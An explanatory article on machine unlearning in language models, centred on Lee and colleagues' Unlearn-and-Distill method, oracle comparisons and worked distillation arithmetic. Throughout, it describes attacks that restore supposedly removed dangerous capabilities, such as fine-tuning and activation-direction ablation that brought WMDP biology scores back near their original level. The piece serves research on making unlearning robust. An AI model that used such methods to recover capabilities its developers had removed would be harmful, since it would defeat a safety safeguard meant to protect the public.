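# Distilling an Unlearned Language Model into a Fresh or Noised Student

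## Unlearning, distillation and relearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something, such as a skill or body of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In AI safety, the target is usually a dangerous capability that a large language model has learned from web text, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Current methods can stop a model from showing such a capability, but a little further training usually brings it back. In June 2025, Lee, Foote and colleagues reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (published at NeurIPS 2025) that a new model, started from random weights and trained only to imitate an unlearned model's outputs, keeps the wanted behaviour and relearns the unwanted capability much more slowly than the unlearned model does. In some tests, it relearned the capability almost as slowly as a model that had never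 trained on the unwanted material.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, the logit of that entry. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary is just "cup", "mug" and "bowl", the prompt "She poured the tea into a" might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.6652, 0.2447 and 0.0900. To write a passage, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product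 of the next-token probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes logits from text. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs the model over enormous amounts of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes the loss −ln p. In the toy example, the loss is 0.41 if the next token is "cup" and 2.41 if it is "bowl". The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Grammar, facts and skills, including dangerous ones, all end up in the weights because they help to predict text.

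Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from the pretrained weights, on a smaller, more specific dataset. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write that pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours. Fine-tuning is fast because it can reuse what the weights already contain. This is a problem for unlearning, because fine-tuning can also quickly restore any supposedly removed knowledge that is still in the weights.

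### Unlearning a capability

Lee and colleagues define robust unlearning as a task with four inputs. The reference model is the trained model before any unlearning, with both wanted and unwanted capabilities. The forget set contains examples of the capability to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the capabilities to keep. In one of their experiments, the forget set was Korean web documents and the retain set was English ones. The fourth input is unlabeled training data, in which nobody has marked which examples relate to the unwanted capability. Labeling is the expensive part at scale, but the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues used needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

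The resulting model gets two scores. The first measures the capabilities it should have kept. The second, the forget score, measures the unwanted capability after someone has tried to restore it. This attempt is part of the test because anyone who can download the weights can try the same thing.

The word "unlearning" also refers to an older problem from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and a model trained on that data may have memorized it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. If A(D) is the model that a training procedure A produces from the data D, and F is the subset of D to erase, the unlearning algorithm should turn A(D) into something close to A(D \ F), the model that A would have produced without F. Exact unlearning requires the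 two models to be statistically indistinguishable, while approximate unlearning allows a bounded gap.

In the privacy setting, the forget set is part of the training data, and retraining without it would solve the problem if retraining took little compute. This would not work for removing a capability such as reading Korean. Someone could supply a few thousand Korean documents as the forget set, but a model retrained without only those documents would still learn Korean from the rest of the corpus. Lee and colleagues therefore use forget and retain sets that are samples of behaviour and need not occur in the training data.

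Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. They are much more doubtful about using unlearning to control capabilities, mainly because a model may rebuild what it lost from harmless knowledge it kept, for instance by working out a synthesis route from ordinary chemistry. This problem would arise even with a perfect unlearning method, and even in a model that never saw the dangerous material.

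An oracle model is trained from scratch on the same data as the reference model, minus everything about the unwanted capability. It is the best available standard for unlearning because it never acquired the capability and so cannot retain it in hidden form. Building an oracle at commercial scale is impractical, since someone would have to find every relevant passage in trillions of tokens, so researchers build them in small experiments where they control the data. The practical counterpart is data filtering, in which developers remove as much of the unwanted material as they can find and then train from scratch.

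An oracle can still learn the capability afterwards. In the arithmetic experiment of Lee and colleagues, where the forget set was multiplication and division, one of the team noted in the comments on the LessWrong post *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that fine-tuning on such problems brought even the oracle to about 50%. A model that reaches 50% after the same fine-tuning may therefore have had no hidden capability. The gap between its relearning curve and the oracle's is the informative measure.

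### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can suppress a capability or remove it, and comparison with an oracle model distinguishes the two. Suppression stops a model from showing the capability, but the weights still make it quick to recover. After removal, the model relearns the capability no faster than an oracle learns it. A latent capability lies between the two and is one that a model does not show but regains with less training than an oracle would need. Ordinary test questions cannot separate suppression from removal, because a model can give almost the same outputs as an oracle and still relearn much faster. Lee and colleagues showed this by training a model to match an oracle's outputs.

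The usual test is a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on forget data and records how fast the capability returns. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), for example, each model unlearns 10% of a dataset and then trains again on a random tenth of what it unlearned. The paper measures how short a prefix of an answer can be for the model to still regenerate the rest. Extraction stays difficult for the oracle throughout the attack, and the oracle's curve is the target for the other models.

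*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) shows how quickly suppression can fail. Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, correctly answered 64.8% of the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on forget examples, reduced this to 38.9%. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then raised the score to 61.0% after 25 steps and 64.5% after 100. A hundred examples can hardly teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. LOCUS, a method proposed in the same paper, held the score to 58.4% after 100 steps. Measuring how much of that is ordinary learning would require an oracle version of Qwen3-8B, and therefore repeating its pretraining.

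In *Bitter Lessons from "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning"*, Bruce W. Lee, the first author of the 2025 paper, suggests why fine-tuning can restore an unlearned capability. Most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the structure behind the capability survives, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect it to the outputs. Lee presents this as an unproven intuition with consistent empirical support.

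A failed attack shows less than a successful one, because a stronger attack may exist. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat each attack at several learning rates, which set the size of the weight updates, and report the attacker's best result. Attacks can also work without fine-tuning. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack by Łucki and colleagues that cancelled certain directions in the internal activations of unlearned models. It restored WMDP biology accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. The survey reserves the term "true forgetting" for a stricter condition than removal, which requires that the internal representations also contain nothing attributable to the forgotten data. No method it reviews meets this condition.

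### Distillation

Distillation was developed separately from unlearning. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer what a large, slow network has learned to a small, fast one. The large network is called the teacher and the small one the student. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give only the correct answer for each example. In distillation, the student trains on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers. For a language model, the possible answers are the possible next tokens.

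To measure how far the student still is from the teacher, the standard choice is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in a text, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵥ pᵥ · ln(pᵥ / qᵥ)

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities weight the terms, so the student incurs a large loss wherever it gives little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL swaps the two roles.

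Suppose the teacher is the toy model from above, and the student is untrained and gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third.

| Token | Teacher p | Student q | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6652 | 0.3333 | 0.460 |
| mug | 0.2447 | 0.3333 | −0.076 |
| bowl | 0.0900 | 0.3333 | −0.118 |
| Sum | | | 0.266 |

The loss at this position is 0.266. Training averages such losses over many positions and changes the student's weights to bring the average down.

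The usual formula has one more setting, the temperature τ. Before applying softmax, one divides all logits of both models by τ, and afterwards multiplies the divergence by τ²:

L = τ² · Σᵥ pᵥ(τ) · ln(pᵥ(τ) / qᵥ(τ))

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so differences among the unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the toy teacher's probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The divergence from the untrained student falls to 0.078, and multiplying by τ² = 4 gives a loss of 0.314. The multiplication compensates for the gradients shrinking by a factor of roughly τ² as the temperature rises.

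Most researchers leave the temperature τ at 1 for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a temperature of 1 worked well across model sizes and that forward KL consistently beat reverse KL. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that this default puts forward KL at a disadvantage, because a confident teacher then assigns almost no probability to alternative tokens. Lee and colleagues used forward KL at a temperature of 1.

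Soft labels contain information that a single correct answer lacks. Suppose the teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.6652, "mug" 0.2447 and "bowl" 0.0900, and the text continues with "cup". One student reproduces these probabilities exactly, and another swaps those of "mug" and "bowl". With the hard label, both students have the same loss, −ln 0.6652 or 0.41, because only the probability of "cup" counts. The KL divergence from the teacher is zero for the first student and 0.155 for the second. The hard label also pushes an untrained student away from "mug" and "bowl" equally, while the soft labels push it away from "bowl" almost three times as strongly as from "mug".

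Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still many times more likely to make that error than to mistake it for a carrot. These small probabilities reflect how the teacher generalizes, and training on them helps the student. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels.

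In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), students learning next-token prediction from a teacher's distributions reached a given loss in fewer steps than students trained on the actual next tokens, especially where the next token was hard to predict. But He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found that where the teacher was least certain of a fact, mixing in its soft labels roughly halved the training signal for the correct answer. A student can therefore get better at predicting text in general and still be slow to learn facts its teacher is unsure of.

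A fresh student starts from random weights and shares none with the teacher, so everything it learns during distillation comes from the teacher's probabilities on the training text. Lee and colleagues use this in a procedure they named Unlearn-and-Distill. They apply an existing unlearning method to the reference model, then distill the result into a fresh student of the same architecture using unlabeled pretraining data.

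## Why matching outputs does not remove a capability

The distillation step of Unlearn-and-Distill takes far more compute than the unlearning itself. That compute would be wasted if an unlearned model that behaves like an oracle had also lost the capability. Unlearning methods often fine-tune the reference model's outputs, ideally until nobody could tell them apart from an oracle's.

In an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what it would have predicted if it had never read them, and fine-tuned it on those estimates. Deeb and Roger (2024) recount in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that Lynch and colleagues recovered the information in several ways, including by simply changing the format of the questions.

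This failure may have occurred because the estimates were too rough, or because matching outputs leaves the capability in place even when the match is nearly perfect. To test which explanation was right, Lee and colleagues trained a real oracle and used its outputs as the target.

### Two settings with a known oracle

Lee and colleagues needed models small enough to pretrain several times, so they used scaled-down versions of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, in two settings.

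| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Capability to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Reference model's training | 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean | 1,000 steps (about 100 million tokens) on all four operations and English text |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps (about 100 million tokens) on addition, subtraction and English text |
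| Score | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy on held-out problems |

The arithmetic problems came from templates. Some were bare equations such as "36 / 9 = 4", and others were short word problems about marbles or cookies. In the oracle's training data, extra English text replaced multiplication and division, so addition and subtraction made up one eighth of the mixture for both models.

The reference models had learned what they were later supposed to forget. The arithmetic model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The language model had a loss per token of 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. Tokenizers split different languages into pieces of different sizes, so the lower Korean loss does not mean that the model was better at Korean.

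### Matching the oracle, then relearning

Lee and colleagues next trained two students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities. One started as the reference model, with everything it had learned, and the other was a fresh student. Both had the oracle's architecture and trained on the same text with the same settings. Training lasted one pass through the reference model's pretraining data for language and 1,000 steps for arithmetic.

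This text included the forget data. The oracle had never trained on Korean, and the students had to reproduce its probabilities on Korean documents. The reference model therefore processed about a billion tokens of Korean while training to predict them as badly as the oracle did. By the end, the KL loss was close to zero for both students in both settings. The ordinary unlearning runs in the same paper lasted only 10 to 500 steps, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the results that followed.

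Lee and colleagues then ran a relearning attack, fine-tuning the matched reference model, the fresh student and the oracle for 500 steps each. In the language setting, this used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's pretraining. In the arithmetic setting, it used about 2 million tokens, with one part multiplication and division to three parts English.

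Each attack was run at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and the model was tested every five steps. The curve plots the attacker's best score among the ten runs at each test, so it may follow different learning rates at different steps. Each point is the best result available to an attacker who stops at that step and happens to have picked the right learning rate, which makes the curve a harsher test than any single run.

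In both settings, the matched reference model relearned the forgotten capability quickly, while the fresh student relearned it slowly, at close to the oracle's pace. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate, so selecting the best run probably did not produce it.

"Slowly" is relative, though, because this attack brought even the arithmetic oracle to about 50%. Multiplication and division problems use whole numbers from 1 to 20, and every division comes out even, so there are at most 400 products to learn, plus the corresponding divisions. The forget set contains half a million problems and must repeat these facts many times. Training on it can therefore teach a model the tested facts, whether or not the model once knew them. The language setting is less vulnerable to this because Korean can't be reduced to a table of 400 entries.

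### From relearning speed to the weights

Before the attack, the matched reference model and the oracle gave almost the same probabilities on English and on Korean. Both then went through the same attack, with the same kind of data, number of steps and choice of learning rates, and the matched reference model learned Korean much faster. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their weights at the start of the attack. The matched reference model's weights therefore contained something that sped up the learning of Korean but did not show in its outputs.

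Matching outputs can leave a capability in place even in a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. If b = 0, the output is 0 whether a is 5 or 0.1. Suppose both versions are then trained towards an output of 1, with the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.01. A single step raises b to 0.05 in the version with a = 5 and to 0.001 in the version with a = 0.1, so the outputs become 0.25 and 0.0001.

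*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also shows that a model's outputs are an incomplete guide to what it has kept. The paper divides a model into a part that computes an internal representation of the input and a final part that turns this representation into a prediction. It then compares the representations of unlearned models with those of a distribution of models retrained without the forget data, since random variation in training makes even two retrained models differ. Unlearned models could appear from their outputs to have forgotten the forget set while information about it remained recoverable from their representations. Recoverable information is different from fast relearning, and a model can have either one without the other.

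In *Bitter Lessons from "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning"*, Bruce W. Lee has a much broader suspicion, that no method applied after training will both be robust and require little compute. The oracle-matching experiment supports part of this. Output training had a better target than any developer could have and far more steps than usual, but the capability still came back quickly. However, the experiment did not test methods that directly change a model's weights or internal representations, which could in principle succeed where output training fails.

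### How equal were the outputs?

The argument assumes that the matched reference model and the oracle had equal outputs, but their outputs were only approximately equal. The KL loss is an average over positions in the training text. Suppose, for example, that it fell to 0.01. The two models could still have a divergence of 1 at every hundredth position and agree perfectly everywhere else. Even if the divergence were 0.01 at every position, they could disagree by up to 7 percentage points about the probability of some group of tokens. The loss also doesn't measure how well the models agree on text unlike the training text. An unusual prompt might elicit some Korean from the matched reference model, just as a new question format elicited knowledge of Harry Potter.

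If so, the leftover capability would have been invisible only in the model's outputs on the kinds of text that the researchers used. This makes little practical difference, because a developer cannot check a model's outputs on every possible prompt, and a capability that returns under an odd prompt is still in the model.

The fresh student's results partly address the objection. Its loss was also close to zero but not exactly zero, and the training did not constrain its outputs on other kinds of text, yet it relearned slowly. Imperfect matching is therefore not enough to make a model relearn fast. The two students' errors may still have differed in kind: the matched reference model's small remaining errors may have been biased towards correct Korean, while the fresh student's were not. Comparing the students' errors on Korean text, token by token, could test this.

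### Stored knowledge or useful features?

A more serious objection is that the reference model may have picked up features that help with any second language, such as ways of tracking context in an unfamiliar script. It had trained on two languages and on twice as many tokens as the oracle. If it has such features, it would also learn Finnish faster than the oracle would, and its speed in relearning Korean would be weak evidence that it had kept any Korean.

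The fresh student was distilled on the same Korean documents and soft labels as the matched reference model, so neither exposure to those documents nor the distillation itself can explain the matched model's fast relearning. But the fresh student never went through the reference model's pretraining, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the Korean text in that pretraining from that of everything else in it.

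The gap is somewhat smaller in the arithmetic setting. The oracle was pretrained for as long as the reference model, and the only difference was that its pretraining data had English text instead of multiplication and division. But when the attack began, the matched reference model had trained for 2,000 steps, including distillation, while the oracle and the fresh student had each trained for 1,000.

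The experiment lacks a model with the same history and a different forgotten language. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Lost but not erased*, a study of speech recognition that asked why people adopted abroad as small children relearn the sounds of their first language unusually fast, even though they no longer speak or understand it. They trained models on German speech, switched abruptly to French, and continued until the models' French was practically as good as that of models trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7% accuracy at predicting the next token). To test how much German remained, they attached the part of a German model that turns sound representations into text. Accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 25.4% for random audio.

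Yet when training returned to German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that Plantinga and colleagues had trained on English before French. The two figures imply that learning a different language first saved less than 2% of the steps, so most of the advantage came from having learned German.

This is good evidence that a network can keep specific traces of a language it seems to have lost, and it makes the same reading of the Korean result more plausible. The two cases differ, though, because the speech models forgot German through long training on French, without an oracle to imitate, and because English and French are both closer to German than English is to Korean.

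The speech experiment also makes the objection less clear-cut. The traces were concentrated in the first four of the twelve layers that process the audio. When the researchers swapped these layers with those of a French-only model, the head start shrank more than when they swapped any later group. These early layers represent simple properties of sound, below the level of individual speech sounds. The surviving traces of German were therefore low-level features that happened to be especially useful for German.

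The source of the head start matters to a developer but not to an attacker, who can recover the capability quickly either way. If the head start comes from generally useful features, eliminating it may also damage abilities the developer wants to keep.

### Relearning speed as a measure

A year before the oracle-matching experiment, Deeb and Roger had raised a different problem with relearning. If a model recovers a capability after a certain number of steps, there is usually no baseline for judging whether that is fast or slow.

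They collected facts that nobody can infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Since the training facts contain no hints about the test facts, any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from knowledge that was already in the weights. To check this, they repeated the fine-tuning with made-up birthdays that the model had never seen. It answered at most 31.2% of four-choice questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

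For facts the models had learned in pretraining, the attack restored accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same fine-tuning, whichever of the three unlearning methods was used. When the model had instead learned the made-up birthdays through fine-tuning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Tests that insert facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. The oracle-matching experiment avoids this problem because its reference models learned Korean and multiplication during pretraining.

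The test works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger point out that it does not cover a capability such as coding, which has no independent parts to divide between training and testing. The same is true of reading Korean. An oracle is the better baseline for such capabilities.

More recently, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge. Methods that push a model's output probabilities away from the original's generally held up better against fine-tuning on forget data, while methods that disrupt internal representations held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A single robustness score can therefore hide a method's weakness to one kind of attack.

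*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports apparent success with an unlearning method called JensUn++. The forgotten knowledge did not resurface when the model was trained further on retain data. This result is useful for developers who worry about undoing their unlearning by accident, but it is a much milder test for latent capability than the attack in the oracle-matching experiment, because retain data contain no examples of what the model is supposed to have forgotten.

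The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the data and the training method. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), texts that resembled the forget set in sentence structure restored more forgotten knowledge than texts on the same topic. LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional parameters, restored it faster than updating all the weights did. Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate in their attack on Korean and arithmetic but used only one kind of data in each setting, so their curves are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Their comparison between the three models is more reliable because they used the same attack on each.

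Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult, and a model can then relearn slowly even though it has kept its knowledge. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model. This is less of a concern for the fresh student, because nothing in its training was meant to obstruct fine-tuning and it relearned at about the same pace as the oracle, which had no hidden knowledge of Korean or multiplication.

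The student's teacher, however, was that same oracle. A developer who had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so in practice the teacher would have to be an unlearned model, which may still have the capability in its weights.

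## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student

An unlearned model is a cruder teacher than an oracle. Fine-tuning has pushed it away from the unwanted capability, but its predictions on forget data may not resemble those of a model that never had it. To test whether such a teacher is good enough, Lee and colleagues used three existing methods to unlearn models in both the Korean and the arithmetic setting, then distilled them. All six students relearned the unwanted capability more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student with the weakest result had a teacher that had lost much of its ability to add and could still do some multiplication.

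### The procedure

Unlearn-and-Distill begins with ordinary unlearning. The reference model trains briefly on a small forget set and a small retain set, the only data that need labels. In the arithmetic experiments, two of the three unlearning methods took just ten steps with batches of 40 problems, so they needed only a few hundred problems out of a million. The resulting model becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed.

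Lee and colleagues then train a student with the same architecture as the teacher, starting from random weights. Both models process the same text, and the student's loss at every position is the forward KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. The text is the reference model's pretraining data, without labels, and the student trains on it for as many steps as the reference model did. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student is the same size as the teacher, so size can't explain any difference in relearning.

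The pretraining data still include the forget text, so half of the student's training text in the language setting is Korean. In ordinary pretraining, a Korean document teaches Korean because the target at each position is the actual next token, but in distillation the target is the teacher's prediction. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary whenever the text is Korean, the student gets the lowest loss by doing the same. A network with random weights already gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so on Korean it has little to learn except to recognize the language and keep its predictions flat. The teacher's predictions on English are still informative, and the student can match them only by learning English.

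This is also why the method needs so few labels. A developer who filters data has to decide whether each document belongs in the training set. In distillation, the teacher's predictions determine what the student learns, because they are informative on some text and uninformative on the rest.

### Three ways to make a teacher

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It minimizes

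L = −L_forget + L_retain

where both terms are the usual next-token loss. The minus sign rewards low probabilities for the actual Korean text, while the retain term protects English. Nothing limits how far this can go. Lowering the probability of the correct token from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the forget loss from 4.6 to 9.2, and another factor of 100 adds another 4.6.

Maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, has a definite target:

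L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on forget text and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. It is zero when every token has the same probability, and further training on the forget set then cannot lower it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

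L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

On forget text, L_misdirect pushes the activations in chosen layers towards a random direction. On retain text, L_preserve keeps them close to the original model's activations. Both are mean squared errors, and Lee and colleagues applied them to layers 5 to 11 of their 14-layer models. RMU changes the model's predictions only indirectly, through the scrambled activations that reach the later layers, and the distilled student trains only on those predictions.

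All three methods depend on the learning rate. Lee and colleagues tried eight rates for each method and task, and chose as the teacher the model with the best compromise between keeping and forgetting. In the language setting, the eight runs ended in these ranges:

| Method | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.56 to 35.13 |
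| MaxEnt | 4.94 to 4.99 | 11.33 to 12.38 |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.27 to 11.28 |

The MaxEnt teacher had a loss of 12.38 on Korean and 4.99 on English. Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. The teacher was therefore close to uniform guessing on Korean. The geometric mean of its probability for the correct Korean token had fallen from about 3% to 0.0004%. For the correct English token, it had fallen by only about a twentieth of its original value.

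GradDiff's Korean loss is far above 12.45, so the model gave the correct tokens much less probability than blind guessing would. This looks more like systematic avoidance of Korean than a lost ability to predict it. RMU damaged English the most. Even its gentlest run raised the English loss to 5.46, higher than the harshest run of either other method. That same run had the lowest Korean loss in the table apart from the original model.

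In arithmetic, GradDiff was also hard to control. At a learning rate of 0.000007, the model still solved 83.25% of the multiplication and division problems. At 0.000008, it solved 1.5% of them and kept 81.5% accuracy on addition and subtraction. At 0.00002, accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18.25%. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this kind of instability to the lack of a target. A method that maximizes a loss has no natural endpoint, so someone has to stop it at the right moment, and stopping slightly late can ruin the model.

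### Relearning after distillation

Lee and colleagues then applied the relearning attack from the oracle-matching experiment to each of the six students. They compared each student with its teacher and with that experiment's oracle, the model trained on filtered data.

The student was more resistant to relearning than the teacher for every combination of method and task. In some cases, its relearning curve nearly matched that of the data-filtered model. The improvement held both at the attacker's best learning rate and on average across all the rates, so it did not depend on the attacker choosing a poor one.

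One of the three unlearning methods lowers the probability of the correct answer, another flattens the predictions, and the third scrambles the activations. The resulting teachers had very different losses on Korean, but all three methods became more robust after distillation. The improvement therefore probably comes from the step they share, in which a new set of weights learns only from the teacher's predictions. The teacher also does not have to predict what an oracle would. Distillation made GradDiff more robust even though its teacher gave Korean text a typical probability of less than one in ten trillion per token, far lower than would be expected from a model that had simply never seen Korean.

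Such extreme predictions complicate the comparison with filtered data. If a student has copied a Korean loss of more than 30, the attacker has to undo those predictions before the model can begin to predict Korean, and the data-filtered model may not have the same handicap. Some of the student's slowness could therefore come from its starting point. But GradDiff's teacher began the attack with the same kind of handicap and still recovered quickly, so the handicap alone can't explain much of the difference between student and teacher. The MaxEnt students are a cleaner test because their teachers guessed almost uniformly on Korean.

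Undertraining is also unlikely to explain why the students relearned slowly. They trained for as many updates as the reference model did in pretraining, and the data-filtered model, which was pretrained normally, also relearned slowly.

All of this evidence comes from the small models used in the oracle-matching experiment. For a public model with 2 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues used a noised copy of the teacher as the student because they had neither the original pretraining data nor the compute to start from random weights.

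### When the teacher is poor

The student of the RMU arithmetic teacher was the exception to the generally strong results. It resisted relearning better than its teacher, but multiplication and division came back faster than in the other arithmetic students. Its teacher had also reached a worse compromise than the others, and no choice of learning rate would have repaired that:

| Unlearning run | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
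|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.75% |
| MaxEnt, learning rate 0.00007 | 83% | 5.25% |
| MaxEnt, learning rate 0.00009 (the teacher) | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| RMU, learning rate 0.000006 | 75.75% | 22.75% |
| RMU, learning rate 0.000008 (the teacher) | 61.5% | 6.75% |
| RMU, learning rate 0.00001 | 44.25% | 2.5% |

The gentler MaxEnt run did better than the RMU teacher on both measures. Even after the RMU run that removed about half of the model's addition and subtraction ability, the model still scored 2.5% on multiplication and division, twice the MaxEnt teacher's score.

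Lee and colleagues conclude that the success of distillation can depend on how well the teacher balances forgetting with retention. The teacher's leftover multiplication ability is the more likely cause, because a student that had learned less addition should, if anything, find multiplication harder to learn. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.25% and the RMU teacher 6.75%. All the scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of 400 problems, of which the MaxEnt teacher would have solved five and the RMU teacher 27.

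Accuracy can also understate what a teacher passes on, because it measures only final answers. Suppose a teacher, asked for 7 × 8, gives 54 a probability of 40% and 56 a probability of 30%. Its top answer is wrong, but its soft labels still train the student to give 56 a substantial probability.

However, the RMU runs in the language setting fit this explanation less well. All eight had a poor trade-off between English and Korean, yet Lee and colleagues report no comparable weakness in the student distilled from one of them. Perhaps a little leftover knowledge restores more of the capability in arithmetic, where the capability consists of a few hundred products, than in a language. RMU may also differ from the other methods in some way that its scores do not capture.

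The experiment distilled only one teacher per method and task, so it cannot separate the effect of a teacher's quality from the effect of the method that produced it. A better test would distill several teachers produced by the same method, such as the MaxEnt models with 12.75%, 5.25% and 1.25% accuracy on multiplication and division, and compare how fast their students relearn. The learning-rate runs had already produced these models, so only the distillation would be new.

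Because the student depends on the teacher, any improvement in unlearning methods would carry over to the student. Unlearning takes at most a few hundred steps, so a developer can easily make many candidate teachers, test them and distill only the best. But for a capability such as weapons knowledge, no short test covers everything that a teacher's predictions might still reveal.

### Other uses of distillation in unlearning

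Training a fresh student to make a model forget is an older idea than Unlearn-and-Distill. In 2022, Chundawat and colleagues proposed gated knowledge transfer for image classifiers, in which a new student learns from a trained classifier's predictions on generated images, except for images that the classifier assigns to a class it should forget. The same group's "bad teacher" method uses random weights in a teacher instead. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes it as learning from a randomly initialized network on the forget data and from the original model on the retain data. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, discuss two more classifier methods from 2023. SCRUB trains a student to agree with the original model on retain data and disagree with it on forget data, and a method by Tarun and colleagues damages a classifier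 with noise, then repairs its accuracy on the classes to keep. Lee and colleagues cite the bad-teacher paper when they introduce their own student-teacher approach. On their team, Alex Cloud suggested combining distillation with unlearning, and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler obtained the first positive results.

Several methods for language models also use distillation but start from the existing weights. UNDIAL trains a model on an edited version of its own predictions. For each token in the forget text, it subtracts a constant γ from that token's logit and fine-tunes the model to match the resulting probabilities. In the toy example from the beginning, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cup", "mug" and "bowl", setting γ to 3 reduces the logit of "cup" to −1. Its probability falls from 0.665 to 0.090, and "mug" becomes the most likely word, with a probability of 0.665. The edited probabilities stay fixed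 during training, so the model has a definite target, as in MaxEnt.

By "robust," Dong and colleagues mean that UNDIAL works reliably across different settings, sizes of forget set and repeated unlearning requests. They tested it on passages that GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, had memorized. Raising γ from 10 to 30 lowered a measure of extractable memorized text from 0.019 to 0.013, compared with 0.202 before unlearning. Over the same range, a score for the quality of the model's writing fell only slightly, from 0.450 to 0.437. Doubling the strength of unlearning in a competing method, negative preference optimization, cut the quality score from 0.685 to 0.026. These results show that UNDIAL is stable, but they reveal little about how fast the passages would return under fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues later included UNDIAL in their relearning attacks, and a student that started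 from a noised copy of its teacher resisted those attacks better than UNDIAL did.

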